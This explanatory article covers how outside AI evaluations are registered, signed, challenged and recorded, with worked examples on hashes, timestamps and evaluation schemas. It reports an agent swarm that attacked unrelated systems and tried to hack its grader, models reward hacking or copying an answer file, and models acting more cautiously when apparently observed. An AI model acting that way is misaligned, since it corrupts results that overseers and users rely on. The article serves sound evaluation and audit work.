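# Third-Party AI Evaluation: Registering Tests, Attesting Results, Challenge Periods and Auditor Records

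## How an outside evaluation goes from plan to accepted result

In third-party AI evaluation, a person or organisation independent of an AI system's developer tests the system. The evaluator gives it tasks, such as exam questions, software to repair or safeguards to break, then scores the results and reports them. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and customers and regulators can use them to decide what to buy or permit. Most of these readers cannot repeat the test. They may not have access to the model version tested, and evaluators often keep tasks private so that later models cannot learn the answers in training. Readers can either trust the evaluator or look for records that someone else can check.

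The evaluator registers the method, runs the test, signs the result and publishes it provisionally. Others then have a set period to object, after which the result becomes final, or the evaluator corrects or withdraws it. Everyone involved keeps notes throughout so that an auditor can later reconstruct what they did and why.

### The promises of September 2026

Outside evaluation became a public issue on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly. He was worried that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly that summer. He was also worried about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader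 that scored them.

A company's promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it, so Amodei's first step was to embed evaluators. These outside staff, with ongoing, employee-like access, would verify safety commitments and report incidents, somewhat as supervisors do inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, as Nolan (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Karpf (2026), who doubted that the industry should police itself at all, reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Within a week more than 100 people had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked for independence, public findings and protection from retaliation. By the end of the month six AI companies had signed a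 voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Companies put outside evaluation into practice unevenly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its terms fell short of what Altman had pledged.

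All of this concerns access. An evaluator with access to the building and its systems can still change the pass mark or misread a score, and outside readers would have no way to know.

### Who takes part, and what each could gain

A model's developer usually controls who may test it. The developer also wants the model to pass, because a pass helps sales. The evaluation specialist Rumman Chowdhury described the usual arrangement as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a summary of her keynote by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Hiring an outsider only partly fixes this. Safety claims still rest on tests that companies produce or vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

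An evaluator whom the developer selects has reasons to please it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company mid-evaluation and fears losing both the job and the next invitation if the result is unflattering. He argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, has an employment check that misses pending job offers and doesn't address developers who hold out future access as a reward. Evaluators can also have reasons to report alarming findings, which bring attention. An organisation that raises money on the dangers of AI may be slow to look for mistakes in such findings.

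An auditor checks claims, practices or results against stated criteria. Being paid for the work can compromise an auditor's independence, and so can making friends while working inside the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedded auditors end up at the Friday staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise their hosts.

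A challenger is anyone who objects to a result, whether an academic, a rival developer or the tested company itself. Rivals gain from delay even when their objection is baseless. The tested company's obvious strategy is to contest every fail but no passes, so if nobody else objects, most of the uncorrected errors will be in its favour.

The user, such as a hospital buying software or a regulator deciding on a release, relies on the result without having produced it. A false result usually harms users, though a purchasing manager who has already picked a product may want a pass as much as the seller does. The people whom the system affects are often not represented in the process, which is part of why the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

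### One test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 500 tasks, with a pass mark of 80%. The model passes if it solves at least 400.

The evaluator starts with preregistration, recording the method and the decision rule before the results are known. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks them to define in advance what they are measuring and to design a protocol that covers the test items, the prompts, the way they query the model and the scoring. In the example, the plan would name the exact model version, the 500 tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the pass mark. The evaluator would enter the plan, ideally in a fixed format, into a register,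 a shared list that gives each evaluation a stable identifier. Without a registered plan, an evaluator could see the model solve 390 tasks, or 78%, and only then set the pass mark at 75%.

A registered plan can allow some changes. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do often have to adjust their prompts over several runs, and the Network's guidance allows this if they document each change, the reason for it and its effect. It is probably sensible to register this tuning phase separately from the scored run, and to count only the scored run.

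The plan may contain tasks that the evaluator wants to keep secret, so the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Publishing the hash commits the evaluator to the plan, because anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

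To date that hash, the evaluator sends it to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together. The signed timestamp shows that the plan existed by then, but the evaluator could already have run the test.

Two things can go wrong during the run that would not show in the plan. The evaluator may test the wrong model, because developers update models without changing the product name and could also supply a version they never intend to release. Or the evaluator may run the test several times and report the best run. Suppose the model has a 78% chance on every task, independently of the others. A single run then reaches 400 about 15% of the time, while the best of five runs reaches it about 56% of the time, so an evaluator can turn a probable fail into a probable pass without falsifying any number. These figures are at the high end, because real models solve some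 tasks almost always and others almost never, which narrows the spread between runs.

The evaluator then signs the result. With a digital signature, the signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software computes a value from the file and the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A signed statement by an identified party about a specific evaluation or result is an attestation. In OpenAI's November pilot, "attestation" instead means OpenAI's formal confirmation of what its employees told the assessor, according to one of the four assessors, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

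Suppose the automated scorer credits the model with 404 tasks, or 80.8%. The evaluator publishes this as a provisional pass and opens a challenge window, a set period in which others may object. Developers tend to want a different period, before anyone outside sees the result. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay can be reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but it also makes it possible for a finding to go unpublished.

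A developer may suppress only part of an evaluation, and the evaluator can make this visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly where.

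A challenger then reads the transcripts and finds that in 14 of the 404 successes the model had copied from an answer file left in the test environment. Without those successes, the score is 390, which is a fail. The developer replies that 20 of the tasks were impossible because files were missing, so the model should get 390 out of 480, or 81.25%, which is a pass. Both objections may be factually right. If the registered plan includes a rule for broken tasks, the parties apply it. Otherwise, they have to argue about what the rule should be when they already know which result each option would give.

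A stated rule also has to define a material difference, which is a discrepancy large enough to require correction or rejection. A correction from 404 to 402 changes nothing for the user, while one from 404 to 390 reverses the verdict. Under some designs, the evaluator or the challenger also posts a bond, money it forfeits if its result or challenge fails. A careful evaluator corrects a result by supersession, which means the new record replaces the old one but the old one stays visible. Withdrawal suits results that recalculation can't fix, such as those from a test of the wrong model.

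The auditor's notes should cover all of this, including what they examined, what they concluded, and the evidence for that conclusion and its limits. Otherwise a later reader will know that someone removed 14 successes but won't be able to judge whether the removal was justified.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A signed and timestamped result that has survived its challenge window looks authoritative, and readers can easily credit it with more than it has earned. It may support any of these claims without supporting the others:

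1. The record is unaltered.
2. The evaluator ran the test as stated.
3. The score is correct.
4. The score supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

Hashes and signatures are very good for checking whether the record is unaltered, but they help much less with the other questions. In the example, the record of 404 could have a valid signature and a matching hash and still be wrong by 14 tasks.

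To check whether the evaluator ran the test as stated, someone has to see the logs, watch the run or repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that replication may require a near-identical model version and complete documentation, including exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and that this is often difficult to achieve. Even then, two honest runs will differ somewhat because the models' outputs vary.

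Whether the score is correct depends on what the scorer counted as success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, where a model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work, and the estimate without those successes was about 6 hours. Signing the records would not have caught the problem, because nobody had tampered with them.

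The procedure helps least with the conclusion, which is where most of the argument ought to be. A score such as 80% on 500 tasks needs interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of tasks that test knowledge of pathogens, where a high score may show that a model could help build a biological weapon, or only that it knows microbiology. A low score may reflect a small token budget. In one test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI rightly concludes from this that such a score describes performance at that budget and in that set-up, not the most the model can do.

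Models may also behave differently in a test than in use. The research nonprofit Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. An evaluator could follow a registered plan exactly and score every answer correctly, and still get results that don't reflect how the model behaves in use.

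### Separate practices, no common standard

Each step is already used in another field. Medical researchers register trials, software publishers sign their releases, some blockchain systems hold results open to challenge before accepting them, and financial auditors keep working papers. AI evaluators have adopted some of these steps in separate projects, but no single standard appears to combine them all, and the combined procedure has no settled name.

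The standards that might have done so are thin or have a different purpose. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work. The Frontier Model Forum said its 2025 account of third-party assessment recorded current and emerging practice because prescribed standards did not exist. That year NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a draft standard for AI testing that would provide a general framework without prescribing methods, because the methods were changing too fast. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing evaluation resources address both how a team builds a system and what the system then does, and that few cover the process from end to end.

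## Schemas and registers for AI evaluations

To check an evaluation, a reader needs to know what the evaluator did, but evaluators often publish scores without that information. An evaluation schema is a fixed list of fields, with their types and meanings, in which evaluators record a test or its result. If two evaluators use the same schema, a reader can compare their results and see which settings differ. Several projects now keep public registers of such records.

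People use "registering" to mean different things in AI evaluation. Registering a test means listing its tasks, code and scoring method so that others can find and run it. Registering a result means entering one model's score from one run, ideally with the settings. Registering an evaluator would mean listing the organisation, with some evidence of who it is and whether it is fit to do the work. None of these is preregistration, because the evaluator can still choose the pass mark after seeing the score.

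### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every Eval Ever is a schema for evaluation results with a public database. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on evaluation practice, launched it in February 2026. By May, it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, from 31 formats (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so most of the database probably consists of numbers from papers, without supporting logs.

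Each record describes one run of one model. The source block shows who produced the result and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard. It also has a field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer, which matters most for outside evaluation and is among the least settled. Batzner and colleagues give this field three possible values: the developer ran the test, an independent party did, or the contributors of the record did. The last overlaps with the other two, because a contributor who ran the test is also either the developer or an outsider. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same records, lists "collaborative" as the third value instead.

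The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* shows that the field's definition was still an open issue in July, partly because some sites collect other people's scores. A proposed fix for LLM Stats, one of these sites, would label each score by who ran the test and record the site's name separately. Even with a clear definition, the field would be coarse, because it would count as third parties both a laboratory that bought ordinary access to a model and a contractor whom the developer chose, paid and can silence.

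The model block records the model's name and how the evaluator ran it, either through a hosted service or with software on their own machines. The same model can give different outputs on different services. Some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, include a date that fixes the version, while others, such as gemini-2.5-pro, don't.

The settings come next, and all of them are optional. They include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the number of samples. For agents, which act in several steps and use tools, evaluators can also record the tools and the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works.

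The results block has one entry per metric and a required field for whether lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test. Scores on the same metric can also use different units. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and some programs average the error per token while others average it per word. For the model Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues converted the same total error into 5.47 by one method and 8.79 by the other. Someone comparing the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the model had got much worse.

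A companion file can record each task on its own line, with the prompt, the model's answer or full transcript, the reference answer and the score. The main record can store a hash of this file, so a reader can tell if someone later replaces it.

Batzner and colleagues tested the item files by rerunning three older open models on fourteen benchmarks and comparing each item's score with the official one. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different examples because the row order in the source data had changed. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers that earned a little credit. An average score would have hidden both problems. The researchers could not always explain a discrepancy, because the original records often lacked details of how the model had been run.

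### One model, two scores

The project's standard example dates from 2023, when people reported two scores for Meta's model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The model got 63.7 with one piece of test software, HELM, and 48.8 with another, lm-eval-harness. Such programs, called harnesses, can differ in how they word a question and how they extract an answer from the model's output. Readers who didn't know which harness produced each score couldn't explain the 15-point gap.

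The problem persists with models much newer than LLaMA 65B. On CocoaBench, a test for agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% when run with the coding tool Codex and 36.6% with the benchmark's own agent software.

Every Eval Ever keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records, each with its own identifier and the name of its harness. The maintainers don't rule on which is correct. This seems right for a database, since both runs may have been done honestly. But a hospital that needs one number would still have to work out which set-up is closer to its own use.

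### Validation and changes to the schema

Contributors submit records as pull requests, which are proposed changes. Software checks that the required fields are present, that each entry has the right type and an allowed value, and that any companion files exist. It warns about likely duplicates but lets them through. A maintainer then reviews the pull request before accepting it, but nobody reruns the test.

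Contributors can also fill in some required fields without supplying the information. Version 0.2.2 of the schema requires the name and version of the harness but accepts "unknown" for both. In July the maintainers had not yet decided whether to accept "unknown" in every kind of field.

Maintainers can add an optional field on their own authority. A change that would break existing records needs a public proposal and an open discussion, after which the maintainers accept, modify, defer or decline the proposal. They aim for consensus, but if they can't reach it, they decide by majority and record the dissenting views in the change log. Records stay valid under the schema version in force when they were submitted. Accepted results never change, so a correction is filed as a new record.

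The original schema included a field if somebody was already reporting it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others were likely to have the information in future. These criteria help describe what evaluators already do, but are bad for getting them to do something new. The hash of a registered plan, for instance, could fail the first criterion until evaluators had started publishing such hashes elsewhere. Evaluators can't add their own top-level field for the hash, because the schema forbids unlisted fields there, so they would have to put it among the "additional details", where few readers would think to look.

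The July review had 79 open comments and no resolved ones. One commenter noticed that records don't include the person who submits them, and another replied that a future mandatory base schema would fix this. Someone else complained that an average over a whole suite of benchmarks looks the same as the result of a single benchmark, so their software couldn't reliably distinguish them. This is normal for a format five months after launch, but anyone who builds an audit procedure on it should expect the fields to change.

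### Listing tests with Inspect Evals

Inspect is open-source test software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Inspect Evals is a collection of tests that run on it. The collection began in May 2024 and grew to more than 120 tests, whose code the maintainers reviewed and hosted. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers could no longer keep up quality and compatibility in a single package, and checking every submission thoroughly created too much friction. Since 8 May 2026 they have accepted only a short file that points to code in the author's own repository.

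The file describes the test and gives a 40-character hash that identifies one exact version of the code. Users therefore get the version that the contributor vouched for, even if the author has since changed the code. The data may still change. The maintainers ask authors to fix the versions of any outside files that the test downloads, but the entry checks in the user guide don't include this.

According to Inspect Evals' instructions for contributors, those checks come in two rounds. First, simple software confirms that the file has the right form, that the repository is public, that the named version exists and that the test isn't already in the register. Nobody can waive these requirements. Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code to check whether the tasks exist and look runnable, whether the description is accurate, and whether the code does anything dangerous, such as stealing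 credentials. A maintainer can overrule Claude, and a contributor can appeal.

Readers have to judge the quality of a listed test for themselves. The maintainers used to require listings to follow their guidelines for validity and scoring, but now only recommend them. They plan to show how well each listing follows the guidelines, so that users can decide how much that matters to them.

A listing can also include results, which are checked even less. Claude's review starts only when someone changes the code version, the tasks or the description. If a contributor changes only a reported score, the change gets the format checks and whatever attention the human reviewer gives it. The score may also come from an older version of the code than the listed one, so a careful reader would compare the two versions' hashes.

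The project has since become more closed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the collection and accepts pull requests only from approved contributors, though it still invites others to list their tests.

### Hugging Face's two files

Hugging Face uses one file to register a test and another to register a result. A benchmark's owner registers the test by adding a file to the dataset. The file describes how to run the test, in a format based on Inspect's. Software checks the file on upload, and Hugging Face staff then decide whether to put the benchmark on an approved list.

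The company hasn't documented how to apply for the allow-list. A reply to Gong's request on the company's forum, *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, traced three successful applications and found that the steps came in a different order each time. In two of the applications, staff manually asked the owners to name the harness beside each score, because the same models had results from several harnesses. The lack of this detail had made the LLaMA scores confusing.

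They had to ask because the result file requires only three fields, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists as the dataset, the task and the value. A valid entry can consist of the name of a science quiz and the number 0.412, with nothing about who ran the test or how. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes submissions under this system as "transparent, versioned, and reproducible". Submissions are versioned because the underlying software, Git, keeps a history of every change, but an entry with only the required fields doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the run.

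An evaluator who runs the test with Inspect on Hugging Face's own computing service can use an optional field to include a token that proves it, and the result then carries a "verified" badge. This is the strongest entry check in any of these projects, because Hugging Face controls the machines, not the person reporting the score.

The result file goes into the model's own repository, which is a problem for outside evaluators. Anyone can propose a score there, but the model's owner can reject the proposal or hide the result, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A developer can therefore keep an unflattering score off its model's page. Models that companies offer only through their own services, including many of those that regulators worry about most, may have no repository at all.

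The Coalition has built a converter that turns an Every Eval Ever record into Hugging Face's short file, with a link back to the full record. Before posting, the converter checks for existing scores for the same model and task and flags any conflict. It handles four benchmarks so far.

The Coalition's site gives results a "verified" checkmark if an organisation submits them through its own Hugging Face account. This is the closest any of these projects comes to registering an evaluator, but the checkmark only ties a result to an account. It doesn't show whether the organisation is competent or independent. Hugging Face's own "verified" badge is largely unrelated and concerns where the test ran.

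### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards for people who read results. The system combines Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then displays warnings beside the scores. It runs no tests and does not itself check whether scores are correct before adding them.

To decide what a good report should contain, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who produce or use evaluations. Their framework covers design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication, and it includes preregistration. But the cards have fields only for what evaluators are likely to publish. Reuel and colleagues leave pre-run commitments to separate preregistration systems, which a card can link to.

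The cards also place each score in a hierarchy of five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several, a single benchmark, a subset of it and a metric. For example, one card traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, to a 500-problem version of the benchmark, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis, and then to the accuracy on one subset, advanced maths. The claim is therefore much narrower than it sounded. The hierarchy also addresses the complaint in the July review about suite averages that look like single results.

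The warnings cover missing settings, gaps in the documentation, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. The check on whether different parties agree is potentially the most useful for catching errors, but it needs scores from at least two parties, and Reuel and colleagues found scores from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations.

### A record of the 500-task test

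The 500-task run from the previous section had a provisional score of 404 against a pass mark of 400. A fairly full Every Eval Ever record of that run might look like this, with field names in plain words.

| Part of the record | Entry | What a reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Evaluator's own run; third party | A number copied from elsewhere |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version number | A comparison with a score from another harness |
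| Model | Developer and model name, dated 2 November 2026; developer's own service | A test of an outdated version |
| Settings | One attempt per task; limit of 10 million tokens | A comparison with a run on a larger budget |
| Result | 0.808 on a scale from 0 to 1; higher is better; standard error 0.018 | A pass that is within the margin of error |
| Individual items | 500 lines with full transcripts; hash of the file | Miscounted successes, copied answers, broken tasks |

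The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of 500 similar tasks. The model passed by 0.008, less than half the standard error, so a reader who saw this entry should hesitate to call the result a clear pass. However, the standard error field is optional.

Someone could find the 14 successes in which the model copied from an answer file only by reading the full transcripts, if the evaluator included them. The 20 impossible tasks might be easier to find, because the item file has a place for error messages. The validation software would detect neither problem, because a record with 404 successes has the same form as one with 390.

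Other errors would not show even in a full record. The schema has no field for a pass mark, so a reader could not tell whether the evaluator had changed it. The evaluator could record it under additional details, but only after the run. The record would also look the same if the evaluator had submitted the best of five runs, or if the developer had secretly served a different model under the same name.

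### Partial records or complete ones

All these projects accept incomplete records, with good reason. Batzner and colleagues wanted to include existing results that a stricter standard would exclude. If an old paper doesn't report a run's temperature setting, it probably can't be recovered, but a score with a known source is still useful. Reuel and colleagues add that earlier reporting schemes failed to catch on partly because evaluators had too many forms to fill in.

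The drawback is that a blank field is ambiguous. The service on which the model ran is missing or "unknown" for about 98% of the runs in Every Eval Ever, and readers can't tell whether contributors didn't know it or chose not to disclose it. An evaluator who wants to hide a problem can omit the setting that would reveal it, and the record will still pass validation.

Conversion software can also record a missing score as a wrong answer. When the converter for lm-eval-harness finds no numerical score for an item, it enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. If a log had no scores for 20 broken tasks, its item file would therefore show 20 failures. In the 500-task example, the developer and the challenger disagreed about whether to count those tasks as failures.

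Evaluators who submit their own runs have much less excuse for leaving fields blank than people who copy numbers from papers, because their software has usually logged the settings and converters exist for three common harnesses. Every Eval Ever has a field that separates fresh runs from copied numbers, so its maintainers could require full settings and an item file for fresh runs, with an exception for secret tasks, while still accepting partial records from papers. Without waiting for the maintainers, a regulator or a large buyer could refuse to rely on any result whose record has blanks in the fields that matter.

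The schema and its worked examples show that evaluators can record the harness, the settings and every transcript in a form that others can read, so evaluators can no longer say they had nowhere to put them. Stricter requirements would not ensure that the entries are true, because an evaluator could invent 500 transcripts, compute a valid hash of the file and pass every automatic check in Every Eval Ever. Hugging Face's token makes this harder, but only for tests that people can run with Inspect on Hugging Face's machines.

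## What hashes and timestamps prove about a test's criteria

Even a full Every Eval Ever record of the 500-task test would not show when the evaluator chose the pass mark of 400. To show this, the evaluator can publish a hash of the criteria and have an outside party date it, which is called a commitment. A commitment takes little effort and the cryptography is reliable, but it proves less than many readers would assume.

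PRML, the Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is a specification for such commitments. Cüneyt Öztürk published it in 2026 with falsify, a free program that carries out the steps. Hardly anyone seems to use PRML yet, but it is a good example because it is short and its documentation openly describes the gaps.

### From a pass mark to a dated receipt

The evaluator first writes the criteria into a short text file, the manifest. PRML requires nine fields, and for the 500-task test they might look like this:

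```
version: prml/0.1
claim_id: (a unique identifier)
created_at: 2026-11-09T09:00:00Z
metric: accuracy
comparator: ">="
threshold: 0.8
dataset:
  id: 500-task-test
  hash: (hash of the task file)
seed: 42
producer:
  id: evaluator.example
```

The metric, comparator and threshold give the decision rule that accuracy must be at least 0.8. The dataset hash fixes the 500 tasks while keeping them secret, and the seed fixes the software's random choices. The creation date proves nothing, because the evaluator supplies it.

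None of the nine fields identifies the model, so an evaluator who filled in only these could test three versions and later say that the manifest referred to whichever one passed. Öztürk's *falsify-inspect* (2026), an add-on for the Inspect test software, also locks the model version and the number of tasks. Outside evaluators should probably treat both as required.

The program then converts the manifest to its canonical form, one exact sequence of bytes, and hashes that. A timestamping authority dates and signs the hash under the internet standard RFC 3161, without needing to see the manifest.

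The hash can also go into Rekor, an append-only log run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash covers every entry. If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the top hash would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy of it could detect the change. Proving that an entry is in the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, about 27 for a log with 77 million entries.

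The log provides a second record of the date in case someone steals the timestamping authority's key and issues backdated timestamps. However, falsify checks its timestamps against Sigstore's authority, so both records come from the same project. An evaluator who expects a serious dispute should also get a timestamp from outside Sigstore.

Anyone who has the manifest and the receipt can later recompute the hash and check the timestamp and the log entry, even offline. For one of falsify's example manifests, this check shows that those exact bytes existed by 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026.

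The evaluator can publish the whole manifest or only the hash and its timestamps. A manifest is so short that hashing alone might not keep it secret. Someone who knew every field except the pass mark could hash the manifest with each plausible pass mark and see which result matched the published hash. The identifier that falsify generates has a long random part, which prevents this as long as the evaluator keeps the identifier secret.

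### PASS, FAIL and TAMPERED

After the run, someone enters the observed score, and the program compares the manifest with the recorded hash and the score with the threshold. In falsify's demonstration, the threshold is 0.85 and the score is 0.934, so the verdict is PASS. A score below 0.85 would give FAIL. When the demonstration lowers the threshold to 0.80 and repeats the check, the hash no longer matches and the verdict is TAMPERED, although 0.934 clears both thresholds. Correcting a typo in the dataset's name would also give TAMPERED, so the verdict doesn't imply that the change mattered or that anyone meant to cheat.

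PRML is good at detecting when an evaluator cheats by lowering the threshold after a model is scored. In the 500-task example, the evaluator's original score of 0.808 gives PASS. If the model had scored 0.78 and the evaluator had then lowered the threshold to 0.75, the verdict would be TAMPERED.

PRML does little to settle the dispute that arose. The challenger enters 390 out of 500 and gets FAIL, while the developer enters 390 out of 480 and gets PASS. The manifest is unchanged, but it has no rule for copied answers or broken tasks, and the program accepts any score entered. Locking the number of tasks at 500 would give the challenger an argument, though the developer could still say that nobody had planned for missing files.

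The evaluator can avoid this by hashing and timestamping the full plan, including the rules for scoring and for handling broken tasks. Both steps work on a file of any length. A nine-field manifest is easier for software to check, but most disputes would be about matters it leaves out.

### Getting different programs to produce the same bytes

Two files can have the same meaning but different bytes. One program may write the threshold as 0.8 and another as 0.80, and the hashes will differ. An honest evaluator could then get the verdict TAMPERED because a database had reformatted the file.

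PRML's canonical form is meant to prevent this. The rules, as falsify's online editor summarises them, include a single text encoding, one kind of line ending, sorted field names and exactly one line break at the end. Öztürk first wrote the program in Python and assumed that the rules were clear. When he rewrote it in three other languages, each version exposed a hole in them:

- The JavaScript version added a space after some values.
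- The Go version put the fields in a random order, because Go does not keep the order of such lists.
- The Rust version wrote one millionth as 0.000001, where Python had written 1.0e-06 and JavaScript 1e-6.

"Alphabetical order" was ambiguous because languages sort accented letters differently, so the rules now require sorting by byte value. The project has 21 test manifests for which all four versions must produce identical bytes, and 60 faulty files that the programs must reject. On 15 November 2026, it issued corrections to resolve further ambiguities, such as how to treat unquoted dates and what counts as a number. The corrections did not change any published hash.

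The falsify documentation calls the four versions independent in one place and says in another that no independent implementation exists. The second description is more accurate, since all four come from one project with a single maintainer, Öztürk. If he misunderstood one of his own rules, all four versions could contain the same mistake.

Evaluators can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the original file and never letting software rewrite it. They can then hash the stored file without converting it to a canonical form. Rules for a canonical form are worth having when records pass through many programs, as they would in a large register.

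### Why a timestamp cannot date the run

A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. Suppose the evaluator timestamps the manifest on 9 November and the run log on 12 November. The evaluator could still have run the test on 5 November, looked at the score, written a manifest to suit it and then timestamped the two files in that order. Timestamping more files wouldn't help, because every timestamp has the same limitation.

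To show that the run came later, the evaluator has to make it depend on something nobody could have known earlier. For example, the plan could commit the evaluator to using the numbers from a public lottery on 10 November to draw the 500 tasks from a pool of 5,000. A run on exactly those tasks can't have happened before the draw. But the evaluator could still have practised on the pool before choosing the pass mark, and so had a good idea of what the score would be.

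In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, public preregistration with feedback. A reviewer or oversight body can ask for small changes before the run, so an evaluator who has secretly finished the test has to repeat it with the changes or refuse them. This could work well for expensive evaluations, but it would do much less to deter someone who can repeat the run overnight.

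### Registering many plans and publishing one

A valid receipt also doesn't show how many other plans the evaluator registered, and this seems to be the most serious weakness.

Suppose a model has a 76.8% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, so it should fail. It will still reach the pass mark of 400 by luck in about 5% of runs. If the evaluator registers 20 plans, makes 20 independent runs and publishes only the best one, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 64%. As with the best of five runs, this figure is at the high end, but an evaluator can get closer to it by varying the tasks.

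An evaluator can also cheat with only one run by registering many pass marks beforehand. Suppose it registers and timestamps 36 manifests, with pass marks at every whole percentage from 60 to 95, and the model then scores 78%. The evaluator can publish the manifest with the 78% pass mark, along with its genuine timestamp receipt, and report a pass without mentioning the others.

Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how much room there is for such selection. She simulated a test of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions that varied features such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence of a general effect.

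Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments, and she notes that standard benchmarks leave fewer choices because the test set and the metric are fixed. An evaluator running a 500-task test still chooses the prompts, the token budget and the number of retries. John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary because they make hidden searches easy. She's right about the danger, but Horton and colleagues are partly right too, because when runs are this cheap, a dated plan is weak evidence unless readers also know how many plans and runs there were.

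Öztürk acknowledges the problem. The documentation for *falsify-inspect* treats selective publication as a question of conduct that a file format cannot settle. That is fair for a file format, but anyone who relies on the result still needs another way to find out whether it was selectively published.

The most direct remedy is to list every registration. A reader who could see all 20 plans could ask for a 0.25% chance of a false pass in each, which would bring the overall chance back to just under 5%. In the example, this would mean raising the pass mark from 400 to about 411. The reader would also see the 36 manifests with different pass marks and know to ignore all of them. However, this works only if the list is complete, and an evaluator could register the plans it wants to hide elsewhere or under another name. A regulator or buyer could partly prevent this by naming one register in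 advance, requiring evaluators to identify themselves there, and ignoring plans from anywhere else.

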